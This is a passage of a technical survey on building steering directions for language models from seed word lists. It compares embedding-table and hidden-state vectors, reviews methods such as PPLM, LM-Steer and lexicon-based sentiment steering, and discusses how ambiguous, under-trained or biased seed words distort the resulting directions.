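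The two methods rank the 15 targets in almost the same order, from "clinic" and "bank" at the top to "luck" and "ambiguity" at the bottom, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. Some words are probably easier to steer towards whatever the method, but the agreement is surprisingly close for vectors from such different sources, and it would be good to see another group repeat the experiment. The paper tests the clue-based vectors on both Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B but reports the table baseline only for Llama.

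Words themselves don't seem to be the problem. The clue lists even steered behaviour in a smaller experiment that the paper calls preliminary. On harmful requests, a vector contrasting "refusal" with words such as "comply" raised the refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66. Contrastive activation addition, which uses a difference in means over multiple-choice questions with opposite answers, raised it to 1.36. The researchers didn't try a table direction on this task.

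### An earlier check on GPT-2

Turner and colleagues, whose "Love" minus "Hate" vector came up earlier, asked whether their vectors worked only by adding extra words to the model's input. If so, the embedding rows should steer as well as the hidden states did.

One experiment compared two ways of building an "Anger" minus "Calm" direction in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. The first used the difference between the hidden states at layer 20, and adding it at that layer with a strength of 10 made the text visibly angrier. The second used the difference between the two embedding rows. Adding it at the same layer and strength made the completions no angrier than they were without steering.

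This comparison put the embedding rows at a disadvantage, because GPT-2-XL's vectors are much shorter near the input than at layer 20. Turner and colleagues therefore also took the difference just before layer 2, when only the first two layers had processed the words. Adding this difference at layer 20 made the text noticeably angrier. Multiplying it by 2.9, to match the length of the layer-20 vector, strengthened the effect, but the layer-20 vector still worked better.

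Length accounts for some of the failure, and the layers account for some too, with the first two contributing a notable amount. Because GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, the test also covers the output side. But the researchers tested only one pair of words, judged the completions by reading them, and didn't rescale the embedding rows themselves.

Recent work that builds directions from single words mostly uses hidden states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds vectors for 500 concepts in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For each word, it gives the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, takes the hidden state at the last token, and subtracts the mean over 100 unrelated nouns. *Steering Awareness* uses the same prompt with 152 baseline words. Neither paper compares its vectors with ones taken from the embedding table, so their choice of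 hidden states isn't evidence against a table lookup. However, a lookup saves little computation, since the alternative is one short prompt per word.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans avoid labelled texts in another way. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, they extract a gender direction by weighting examples with probabilities.

### What the tests leave open

Neither test used a full list of seed words from an output table, the version with the strongest theoretical support. The Llama directions came from the input table, so later layers had to convert them into a form that could steer the output. The completions with "clinic" and "guilt" in the wrong place suggest that this conversion worked for the word but not for its role in the sentence.

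The Llama task was also narrow. Replacing "treasury" with "bank" requires distinguishing two words that share most of their meaning, using a direction built from just two rows of the embedding table. A broad concept such as positive sentiment may be easier because there are many words to average. It would still need an opposite to subtract, since Turner and colleagues found that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" produced rather unloving text, even with vectors built from hidden states.

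Both experiments used open generation, where the steered model has to produce sensible text. Researchers often test steering with multiple-choice questions instead, and a word-list direction could look much better on those. If the direction is the average of the output-table rows for positive words and the right answer is a positive word, adding the direction near the output will almost always favour that answer. Multiple-choice questions also wouldn't show any damage to fluency.

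A useful experiment would take one model with two tables, build directions from both with full lists at each pole, and tune each direction separately under the same perplexity limit.

Even if these directions steer well, simpler methods may work better. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced the AxBench benchmark and used it to compare steering methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting outperformed all the other methods, and fine-tuning came second. When a prompt can simply request the desired output, such as a positive review, it is probably the better method to try first.

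### Older methods that steer with a vocabulary

Word lists could control language models before steering directions became common. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced a method known as PPLM, which ICLR Blog Track's *PPLM Revisited* (2022) counts among the first works on controlled text generation. It takes a list of words for a topic and measures how likely the next token is to be on the list:

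$$s = \log \sum_{w \in P} p_w$$

Here $P$ is the list and $p_w$ is the probability of word $w$. PPLM then computes how small changes to the model's stored keys and values, the vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens, would affect $s$, and shifts them in the direction that raises $s$. It makes 3 to 10 such updates for each token before drawing it from the updated probabilities.

PPLM looks very different from averaging rows of a table, but the two are close relatives. Without the final rescaling, the direction in which $s$ rises fastest at the last hidden state is

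$$\nabla_{h_L} s = \sum_{w \in P} q_w u_w - \sum_t p_t u_t, \qquad q_w = \frac{p_w}{\sum_{w' \in P} p_{w'}}$$

The first sum is a weighted centroid of the listed words' unembedding rows, and the second is a baseline, the average row under the model's next-token prediction. This is the usual word-list method, except that the weights and baseline change at every token. A listed word gets more weight when it already fits the sentence, so PPLM, unlike a fixed centroid, pushes less toward a noun where the grammar calls for a verb. PPLM also carries the push back through the layers for the specific text being generated, while the Jacobian lens uses an average over many texts.

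Dathathri and colleagues tested word lists for seven topics on a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. One sample about potatoes, steered with a science list, contained the listed word "research" and the related word "health", which wasn't on the list. Their automatic and human evaluations both found that PPLM controlled the topic while keeping the text fluent. But PPLM gets help that a bare steering direction doesn't, because it also penalises departures from the unsteered model's probabilities, blends the steered probabilities with the original ones, and can discard repetitive samples or pick the best of several.

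It is also slow. Han and colleagues found that a version guided by a trained classifier instead of a word list took 270 times as long to decode text as the unsteered model. Their own method, LM-Steer, took 1.24 times as long as the unsteered model.

LM-Steer replaces each unembedding row $u_t$ with $u_t + \epsilon W u_t$, where the matrix $W$ comes from training on labelled texts and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. The logit becomes

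$$z'_t = z_t + \epsilon\, h_L \cdot (W u_t)$$

The extra term depends on the hidden state, so it can raise a word's logit in one context and lower it in another. A fixed steering direction at the last layer would shift each word's logit by the same amount in every context.

Han and colleagues happened to test something very like that fixed version too. Their "soft blacklist" learns one constant for each token and adds it to the token's logit in every context. They show that adding a learned vector to the last hidden state has a similar effect. The soft blacklist therefore gives a rough idea of how far last-layer steering could go if labelled texts, and not someone's word list, decided which words to favour. The results for steering GPT-2 models of various sizes towards positive text were:

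| Method | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0% | 0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM with a classifier | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| Soft blacklist | 86.4% | 25.6% | 99.5 |
| LM-Steer (762 million parameters) | 90.7% | 41.2% | 41.2 |

After a neutral prompt, fixed shifts in the vocabulary did almost as well as LM-Steer. After a negative prompt, where the model has to reverse the text's sentiment, they did much worse than LM-Steer, and the text was much less fluent.

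The gap was smaller when the task was to avoid toxic language. The average toxicity of the worst continuation for each prompt was 0.527 for unsteered GPT-2, 0.270 with the soft blacklist and 0.249 with LM-Steer. On this task the soft blacklist had the lower perplexity, 18.3 against 28.3. Much toxic text contains insults and swear words, so discouraging certain words reduces toxicity considerably. "Stupid" and "idiot" were near the top of Han and colleagues' list of the words their trained matrix affected most, and an engineer could have written much of that list by hand.

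## What is gained by running the seed words through the network?

The tests on Llama and GPT-2 suggest that a model's layers are a better source of word vectors than its embedding table. An engineer can use the same seed words but average their hidden states at the layer to be steered instead of looking up their embeddings, which still requires no labelled texts.

Several studies have built directions this way or by a close variant. None of those below also tested a table lookup, so they show what such directions can do, but not how much of the same effect a lookup would have produced.

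### What the layers add

Subtracting the embedding row for "sad" from the row for "happy" gives a vector that turns "sad" into "happy" exactly, but only when added before the first layer. To do the same at a later layer, we can use the difference between the two words' hidden states at that layer, though the swap is exact only if the word is the model's entire input. In longer texts it is approximate, but the vector still comes from the model's own hidden states, so it has the coordinates and roughly the scale that the later layers normally receive. Using hidden states also removes the need to choose between the embedding and unembedding tables.

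The layers also combine the pieces of split words. Qwen3's tokenizer splits "abhorrence" into "ab", "hor" and "rence", none of which means much alone. Attention can carry information from the first two pieces to the position of the third, where the hidden state can represent the whole word.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, using 500 words that are single tokens in five models. They split each word in two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port". They then computed a vector from the model's hidden states after it read the pieces, and looked for the closest match among the Jacobian-lens vectors of the 500 whole words. The right word came first in 98.0 to 99.8% of cases, compared with 23.4 to 66.8% when they simply averaged the vectors of the two pieces. They had tuned their method on other single-token words to agree with vectors of this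 kind, which helps it here, but the gap is too large for the tuning alone to explain.

Running an ambiguous seed word such as "bank" through the network on its own doesn't determine which sense is meant, so the word still needs a surrounding phrase or a list of clues like those in *AutoLexSteer*.

Some information in the hidden states is also available from the embedding table. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, sorted sentences into two groups by their position along the strongest direction of variation in a hidden layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A linear classifier using the average of each sentence's embedding rows predicted the groups at least as well as the model did from examples in its prompt. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so this doesn't show that a plain average of rows gives the right direction.

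### A sentiment lexicon in eleven languages

The largest test of a plain word list is *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*. It runs each entry of its pleasant and unpleasant NRC-VAD lists through the model without any surrounding text. The vector of an entry with $n$ tokens is the average of their hidden states:

$$\phi_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_{\ell,j}(w)$$

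The direction at each layer is the difference between the two lists' averages. One version uses only the English lexicon and the other pools eleven languages.

Google's Gemini wrote 1,000 neutral sentences, such as "He turned on the computer", and translated them into the other ten languages. Three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters then continued these 11,000 prompts, once with positive steering and once with negative. A continuation counted as a success if GPT-4.1 found the intended sentiment in it and a language classifier found that it was still in the prompt's language. The table gives the success rates with the English list, then with the multilingual one.

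| Language of the prompt | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0%, 94.3% | 44.5%, 45.1% | 66.4%, 65.8% |
| Chinese | 86.8%, 86.2% | 53.4%, 48.0% | 34.3%, 33.1% |
| Indonesian | 82.3%, 82.0% | 42.9%, 46.8% | 38.6%, 37.0% |
| Basque | 54.7%, 60.7% | 9.2%, 12.2% | 19.6%, 20.4% |
| Hausa | 54.6%, 58.9% | 1.8%, 2.1% | 9.3%, 9.6% |
| Javanese | 37.8%, 37.9% | 10.2%, 9.8% | 4.7%, 4.2% |

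Most unsteered continuations were neutral, so the English result for Gemma shows that a word list can steer very well. The same list did less than half as well in Qwen, so success in one model is a poor predictor of success in another.

Pooling the languages made little difference. In the four languages with a moderate amount of training text, it raised the success rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points in Gemma and Qwen and 1.4 in Llama. In the four with the most text, it lowered the rate by about one point. The two directions are nearly parallel, so large differences would have been surprising. Some failures had little to do with sentiment. In Sundanese, the multilingual direction gave Gemma's text the intended sentiment 63.7% of the time, but only 46.1% of the continuations were in Sundanese.

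These rates are slightly inflated because, for each combination of model, language and list, the researchers tried steering all layers, half of them, or five, and reported the setting with the highest success rate.

They also had to steer only part of each hidden state, because adding the full direction produced gibberish in early trials with Qwen and Llama. They trained a classifier made of decision trees to separate positive entries from negative ones, and changed only the coordinates that the trees used. In 100 trials with Gemma in Hausa, this produced the intended sentiment 66% of the time, compared with 17% when they changed the same number of random coordinates in the same layers.

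The paper attributes the gibberish to noise in the other coordinates, but dropping them also made the steering vector much shorter. In Qwen, the full vectors reached a length of about 1,150, while the selected parts stayed below 50. At a strength of 0.2, the lowest for which the paper shows gibberish, the full vector is therefore scaled to a length of as much as 230. The selected part is scaled to less than 40 at a strength of 0.75. The full vector might also have worked at a much lower strength.

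Averaging over bare words may have caused some of the trouble. In many models, the hidden state at the very first position is far longer than the others, whatever the text is about. If positive entries had two tokens on average and negative ones three, the difference between the lists would contain roughly $\tfrac12 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$ of that long vector, which has nothing to do with sentiment. The paper doesn't test this explanation. A simple precaution is to put the same few words in front of every seed and average only over the seed's own tokens.

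Even with selected coordinates, strong steering reduced the text to fragments and repetition. The English direction often did this in other languages at strengths of 0.75 and above. The multilingual direction was shorter and more stable, but it could also break Gemma's text at a strength of 1. In Gemma, its length was about 5,000 before coordinates were selected, compared with about 2,000 for a direction built from Javanese words. The researchers conclude that the strength should be adjusted to the language. When they rescaled the English direction to the length of the multilingual one, its success rate in Hausa rose from 54.6% to 56.1%. The multilingual direction reached 58.9%, so length explains part of the difference.

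The lists for the other languages are machine translations of the English words and keep the English ratings. The researchers warn that this can impose English ideas of what is pleasant, for example on Javanese norms of politeness. They also didn't measure fluency. Their judge was less reliable in Javanese, where a native speaker confirmed 78% of its labels, compared with 96.7% in the English check.

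The paper presents lexicons as a substitute for labelled sentences but includes no comparison with a direction built from them. The Gemma results are still encouraging for a language without labelled sentences.

### A fixed prompt around each word

The "Tell me about" vectors mentioned earlier come from prompts that begin the same way for every seed, and they need no data beyond the seeds and the baseline words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* added these vectors at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. For 242 of the 500 words, the model reported an injected thought in at least 32% of trials. It never reported one when nothing had been added.

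Getting a model to name the concept is a modest achievement for a steering vector. As the paper points out, it is unsurprising that a model can write "bread" after someone adds a "bread" direction in a late layer. Detection of the injection is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues included trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model towards a concept, and four open-weight models often wrongly identified these as injections. The models may have detected something unusual without being able to identify its source.

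The geometry of the 500 vectors is more useful for building a seed list. The direction along which they vary most accounts for 18.4% of the variance and is nearly the same as the difference between the detected and undetected concepts. When the researchers read that difference with the logit lens, one end corresponded to "facts" and "knowledge" and the other to "confused" and "ambiguous". So single-word vectors differ in something that isn't specific to any concept, even after a baseline is subtracted. If the seeds all sat at one end, their centroid would include it. A second pole with similar kinds of words should cancel most of it.

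### Seeds that are phrases

A list of seed words for calm might include "peace of mind", which has no row of its own in the embedding table. Averaging the rows of its tokens would ignore their order, so "peace of mind" would get the same vector as "mind of peace".

Gong and colleagues put the phrase into a prompt that asks the model to remember a concept, followed by the unrelated statement that the capital of France is Paris. They take hidden states from that statement, after the model has read the whole phrase:

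$$v_C = \sum_t a_t\left(h_t(C) - \mu_t\right)$$

Here $h_t(C)$ is the hidden state at position $t$ of the statement when the phrase is $C$, and $\mu_t$ is the background for that position. The weights $a_t$ add up to 1 and come from a calibration on single-token concepts. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the calibration takes about six minutes on one A100 GPU, not counting the time to compute the Jacobian lens.

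The lens also makes it possible to move the vector to another layer. If $J_c$ and $J_s$ are the average Jacobians of the original and the new layer, the method looks for the vector $v$ that minimises

$$\lVert J_s v - J_c v_C \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$$

The first term matches the usual effect on the last hidden state, and the second keeps $v$ from becoming very long. An engineer can therefore compute the phrase vectors once and try several layers.

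The steering test used pairs of fill-in prompts whose answers depend on an unstated concept. One prompt describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to think of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". Gong and colleagues removed the vector of the unstated concept, added the vector of the partner prompt's concept, and checked whether the partner's answer appeared. The ranges cover five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters:

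| Change to the hidden state | Partner's answer in the top ten | Original answer still in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one concept and add the other | 27.6–60.2% | 3.8–31.8% |
| Only add | 20.1–58.0% | 8.3–48.7% |
| Only remove | 3.9–5.4% | 30.0–43.2% |
| Add a random vector of equal size | 1.7–4.8% | 89.6–97.4% |

Ordinary steering corresponds to the second row. It brings in the new concept nearly as often as the full swap, but leaves more of the old one in place. The answer differs from the added phrase, so the vector does more than make the model repeat that phrase. But the test covers only short answers, and Gong and colleagues didn't average several phrases into one direction.

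### Emotion words as sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Ideally, each vector in the set stands for one recognisable feature. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such features to turn lists of emotion words into steering directions.

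Their lists come from a database in which people named three words that each cue brought to mind. For "joy", they collect the words people gave in response to it and the cues that made people think of it. They run these words through the model and keep up to ten whose features most resemble those of "joy".

The ten words still activate many features, 986 for "fear" in Gemma 2 9B. Non-negative matrix factorisation then describes the words' activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns, which reduced the features for "fear" to 45. The steering direction is the plain sum of these features' vectors. Unlike a centroid, this direction omits most of the features that happened to be active for individual words. An engineer can also inspect the features and delete an unwanted one.

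Wu and colleagues tested the directions by having Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B write a sentence around each of 400 neutral words, then scoring the emotions with a separate classifier. As they raised the steering strength from 0 to 20, the score for the intended emotion rose steadily in both models, and the scores for other emotions generally fell.

The results are less consistent in their examples of longer answers. Steering towards anger turned praise for a painting into "This isn't art, it's an insult!" But steering towards amusement merely made a customer who had missed a sale "disappointed, but trying to stay optimistic". Wu and colleagues say that consistent control over all 26 emotions remains difficult, especially at high strengths. They also tuned the number of features for each of the six emotions in the main test and didn't compare the result with a simple average of hidden states,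 so it's unclear whether the added complexity helps. The method also requires an autoencoder for the chosen model and layer. Training one takes a lot of compute, and Wu and colleagues used public ones.

### Using the seed words to sort prompts

Seed words can also take the place of labels on a collection of texts. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, have two lists for gender, with entries such as "she", "woman" and "girls" on one and "he", "man" and "boys" on the other. They show the model a sentence, ask which gender it describes, and add up the probabilities of each list's words as the next token. The score of prompt $x$ is

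$$s_x = P_x(\text{female words}) - P_x(\text{male words})$$

Prompts with a score above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 the male group, and the rest are neutral. The vector for the female group is a weighted average of its hidden states, measured from the neutral average $\bar h_0$:

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_{x} s_x\,(h_x - \bar h_0)}{\sum_{x} s_x}$$

The male vector $v_M$ follows the same formula. Scaling both vectors to length 1 and subtracting gives the direction. The average doesn't include the word vectors, so a word's other meanings can't affect it directly. The method requires suitable texts (800 prompts for each gender plus the neutral ones) and a question that the seed words naturally answer.

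To reduce gender bias, Cyberey and colleagues change each hidden state in proportion to how far it already lies along the direction $\hat v$:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

With $\lambda = -1$, this removes the gender component, and with $\lambda = -2$ it reverses it. They measured bias as the root mean square of $s_x$ on new prompts, where 0 means no preference for either list. They tested eight models, including these four:

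| Model | No steering | Difference in means | Probability-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The weighted direction did better in six of the eight models, equally well in one and slightly worse in Ministral. Both methods start from groups sorted by the seed words, so the comparison shows the value of the weights and the neutral baseline, but not whether seed words work better than human labels. The score also uses the same word lists used to build the direction, so tests on other tasks are more informative.

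In one such test, Qwen-1.8B had to choose a pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence. The sentences' positions along the direction correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for female or male pronouns, but most sentences lay on the female side, including many for which the model preferred "he". Steering therefore corrected the male-leaning sentences too little. Subtracting the average hidden state of a third of the new sentences largely fixed this, so a direction may need a new zero point for each task.

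In another test, the model named a person's job from only their first name and industry. After a similar adjustment, steering narrowed the gap between feminine and masculine names for most of the job titles with the largest gaps, which included "software engineer" and "nurse". None of those titles was on the seed lists.

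## How does the choice of seed words distort the direction?

All the methods so far start from a fixed list of seed words. But if a word on the list is ambiguous, the average will include its other meanings, along with anything the words have in common besides the concept. An engineer can fix many of these errors by changing the list.

### Words with several senses

An embedding table has one row for "cold", which has to serve for both cold weather and a cold reply. Suppose we want a direction for friendliness and choose "warm", "kind", "friendly" and "generous" against "cold", "cruel", "hostile" and "selfish". In an invented table, the first four words score 1 for friendliness and the others −1. "Warm" and "cold" also score 3 and −3 for temperature. The difference between the two centroids is then

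$$\bar P - \bar N = \left(\frac{4-(-4)}{4},\ \frac{3-(-3)}{4}\right) = (2,\ 1.5)$$

Because one of the four word pairs is ambiguous, the direction represents temperature nearly as much as friendliness. A model steered with it might write friendly conversations that take place on a beach, much as the "bank" direction earlier led to a river.

A longer list of seed words dilutes their stray senses if those senses are all different. "Kind" can also mean "type", and "generous" can describe a helping of food, but these unrelated senses partly cancel. Adding "sunny", "icy" and "frosty" would not dilute the weather sense, because all three words share it. If the seeds go through the network first, a phrase such as "a cold reply" can make clear which sense of "cold" is meant. With a table lookup, the only remedy is to choose a less ambiguous word.

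### Rows with too little training

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually comes from a smaller collection of text than the one the model is trained on, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents ways to find them. One such token, "SolidGoldMagikarp" from GPT-2's vocabulary, can make some models behave strangely.

If a token almost never appeared in training, its row contains almost no information about its meaning. In the embedding table of an untied model, training updates a row only when its token appears in the input, so the row stays near its small initial value, or shrinks steadily towards zero if training uses weight decay. In an unembedding table or a tied one, every training step lowers the scores of tokens that weren't the right answer. Tokens that are never right all get similar updates, so their rows end up pointing in a similar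 direction.

Subtracting the table mean $\mu$ turns a row of near-zero values into roughly $-\mu$. If the engineer then scales the seed vectors to length 1, this vector counts as much as any real word's. In a tied table, an untrained seed would instead add the direction that untrained tokens share, and steering along it would raise the scores of all untrained tokens.

In each model, Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens they most suspected of being under-trained and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. These tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. How many there were depended heavily on how well the tokenizer matched the training data. Pythia 6.7B, which was trained on the same dataset as its tokenizer, had 14 confirmed cases, while OLMo 7B, which uses essentially the same tokenizer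 with different training data, had 178.

Many of the confirmed under-trained tokens are usernames, scraps of code or fragments of longer words, so a list of everyday English adjectives is fairly safe. The risk is greater with rare words, with other languages, and when every capitalised variant of a seed is automatically averaged. The warning sign in an untied model is an unusually short embedding row; in a tied model, it is a high cosine similarity with the average of rows known to be unused. In OLMo, both measures tracked how often a token had appeared in training across the whole range of frequencies, so they can also identify seeds that are merely rare.

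### Traits the words share by accident

Suppose an engineer builds a cheerfulness direction from the embeddings of "merry", "blithe", "jolly" and "gay", taken from an old thesaurus, minus those of "depressed", "stressed", "anxious" and "burnt-out". The lists differ in era as well as mood, so steering towards cheerfulness may make the text sound Victorian. "Gay" is also a poor choice because its main sense has changed.

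A mismatch in part of speech can cause a similar error. If one side has the nouns "joy" and "delight" and the other has the adjectives "sad" and "gloomy", the direction also runs from adjectives to nouns. Adding it near the output would make nouns more likely even where the grammar requires an adjective.

Ready-made lists have these faults too. *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, Cultural Cartography's tutorial for the text-analysis package text2map, lists the package's eleven word pairs for purity. One pairs the adjective "stainless" with the noun "stain", although "stainless" probably occurs mostly next to "steel". "Purity" appears twice on one side and "stain" twice on the other. Four negative entries, such as "impure" and "uncleanliness", begin with a negating prefix, compared with two positive entries, "untainted" and "immaculate".

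Kozlowski and colleagues provide evidence that such overlaps affect a language model's behavior. They scaled a direction to 0.35 times the length of a word's embedding row, added it to the row, and rescaled the result to the row's original length. They then had the model choose which of two words, such as "kind" and "cruel", was more associated with the original word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to choose "kind".

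Across the 28 scales, these side effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two directions. For the most closely aligned scales, the average effect was 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 3 model and smaller in the larger ones. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* reports the same proportional pattern for steering in hidden states. Steering should therefore shift an accidental trait roughly in proportion to that trait's cosine similarity with the direction.

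Some overlap between scales, however, reflects how people judge things. Scales with higher cosine similarity also tended to have more strongly correlated human ratings (r = 0.76). For example, people tend to rate things they consider beautiful as kind too. This overlap doesn't need to be removed from a seed list, but differences in era and part of speech do, because they aren't part of a concept like cheerfulness.

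### Lists that contain their compilers' assumptions

The most thorough study of published seed lists, *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021), is about measuring bias in text. It gathered 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and others drew on psychology, census data, dictionaries or crowd workers. The papers didn't always give reasons for choosing particular words.

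One list for ugliness contained "fat", "chubby" and "wrinkled", so steering away from ugliness with it would also steer away from fat and old people. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so the result of any test of whether a text associates women with housework would partly reflect the compiler's choice of words. A list for unpleasantness included "divorce", "poverty" and "cancer", which are unpleasant but also topics in their own right.

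Antoniak and Mimno then tested how much the choice of list matters. They trained word2vec on *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles and book reviews, and repeated the training on 20 resampled versions of each collection to separate the effect of the lists from chance.

One test measured how similar six published lists of female words were to the average vector of a list of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but their results varied widely for reviews of history books and biographies. A scholar asking which genre portrays women more negatively could therefore reach different conclusions with different lists.

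Another test measured how well a direction separates the two lists that define it. It ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction and takes the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. These are some of the results for the Wikipedia vectors:

| Lists | Separation |
|---|---|
| Career ("executive", "management") and family ("home", "parents") | 0.933 |
| Female ("sister", "mother") and male ("brother", "father") | 0.909 |
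| Female ("countrywoman", "sororal", "witches") and male ("countryman", "fraternal", "wizards") | 0.375 |
| Black surnames ("Harris", "Robinson") and white surnames ("Harris", "Nelson") | 0.050 |

Both gender rows come from published research and are meant to represent the same concept. The surname lists fail simply because they share names.

They also generated random lists, each made of a word and its four nearest neighbours, and looked at the differences between paired words. The more similar the two lists were, the less of the variation in these differences a single direction explained (correlation −0.67). This is another reason to check the length of $\bar P - \bar N$ before scaling it to 1.

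How the seed words are paired also affects directions built from principal components, but not the difference between two plain centroids. Antoniak and Mimno found that the single dominant component disappeared when they shuffled the gender pairs. When they shuffled pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the first component explained more variation than it had with the intended pairs.

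Even a balanced list may not represent two opposites equally well. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a study of race in word embeddings, points out that subtracting one pole's centroid from the other's assumes the poles are symmetrical and equally informative. Writers often leave unstated whatever they regard as normal, so the words for that pole may carry little information about it.

### Do the pairs point the same way?

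Boutyline and Johnston, in *Forging Better Axes* (2023), looked for a measure of a seed list that predicts how accurate its direction will be. As *Cultural Cartography* quotes them, the best predictor was PairDir, which measures how parallel the differences between paired words are. If "soft" minus "hard" points the same way as "supple" minus "tough", the two pairs probably represent the same property.

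The tutorial repeats one of their examples with word2vec vectors from Google News:

| Pair | PairDir |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.297 |
| softest–hardest | 0.256 |
| softer–harder | 0.229 |
| supple–tough | 0.192 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.144 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.124 |
| mushy–solid | 0.110 |
| delicate–dense | −0.004 |
| Average | 0.169 |

The score correctly flags "delicate" and "dense", which aren't really opposites. But the three best pairs are forms of the same two words, so they are bound to agree with one another. A list can therefore get a high score because it includes several forms of the same words.

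Both this work and *Bad Seeds* used static embeddings. The closest equivalent for language models is the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, but they tried only one list for each scale. Better lists might have improved the scales that matched human ratings least closely. They also left out some scales, such as deserving–undeserving, because they couldn't find enough suitable pairs.

### How stable is a list of a given length?

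If two people independently write seed lists for the same concept and the lists' centroids point in very different directions, at least one centroid represents the concept poorly. We can estimate the expected agreement between two such centroids from a single list.

Let the centred seed vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of $\rho$ between different words. If the two lists come from the same pool of suitable words, a word from one list also has an average cosine similarity of $\rho$ with a word from the other. The dot product of the two centroids is then $\rho$ on average. The squared length of each centroid is about $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, as in the earlier formula for categories. Dividing the first by the second gives

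$$\cos(\bar A, \bar B) \approx \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Psychologists use the same formula to predict how consistent a questionnaire becomes when they add questions. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) similarly examines whether the words used to measure gender bias give consistent scores.

| Words per list | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
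| 5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

With $\rho = 0.2$, the engineer needs 36 words to reach an expected agreement of 0.9. For a direction with two poles, the engineer can use the differences between paired words, scaled to length 1, as the vectors. If the PairDir scores above are average cosine similarities, which they appear to be, the soft–hard list has $\rho = 0.169$, and its eight pairs give an expected agreement of 0.62.

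The formula assumes that both lists are random samples from one pool, which real lists seldom are. Inflected forms and close synonyms raise $\rho$ without adding much information, so the estimate for the soft–hard list is probably too high. If two authors understand the concept differently, their words will also agree less across the lists than within them. The formula is approximate, and it is more accurate for long lists than for very short ones.

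$\rho$ measures everything the seeds share, including accidental traits. Suppose each seed has a component of 0.4 along the concept and 0.3 along a perpendicular direction for old-fashioned style, and that the rest of each vector is unrelated to the others. Then $\rho = 0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$. A list with the same concept component but no shared style has $\rho = 0.4^2 = 0.16$.

| List | Expected agreement with a similar list | Cosine similarity with the concept |
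|---|---|---|
| 10 old-fashioned words | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 50 old-fashioned words | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 words with no shared style | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The clean list of ten words gives the least stable direction, but also the one closest to the concept. The old-fashioned list can never do better than 0.8, however long it gets, because every new word has the same old-fashioned style. An engineer should therefore deal with unwanted traits that the seed words share before adding more words.

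### Repairing a list

A drop-one check finds words that don't fit the rest by measuring the cosine similarity between each seed and the average of all the others. The lowest scores often belong to ambiguous words, untrained rows or mistakes. Dropping "delicate–dense" from the soft–hard list would raise the average PairDir score to about 0.226 and the expected agreement from 0.62 to 0.67, even though the list gets shorter.

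A low score is a reason to check a word, but deleting low-scoring words automatically can make the list worse. In a list of old-fashioned words for cheerfulness, for example, the one modern word may look like the outlier. Repeated deletion also tends to leave a cluster of near-synonyms and lose the rest of the concept. *Bias Silhouette Analysis* describes a method for checking measures of bias. The method repeats the measurement with several subsets of a word list, not just with single words removed, on one embedding model known to be biased and one known to be unbiased.

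Replacing a seed word needs human judgement too. To replace "delicate" in its pair with "dense", Boutyline and Johnston scored about 100,000 candidates with PairDir and read through the top 100 for one that made sense. When Cultural Cartography tried 100 random words instead, the best partner for "dense" was "vomitous", followed by "doosras", a kind of delivery in cricket. None of the 100 scored above 0.06. It may be easier to replace both words in the pair.

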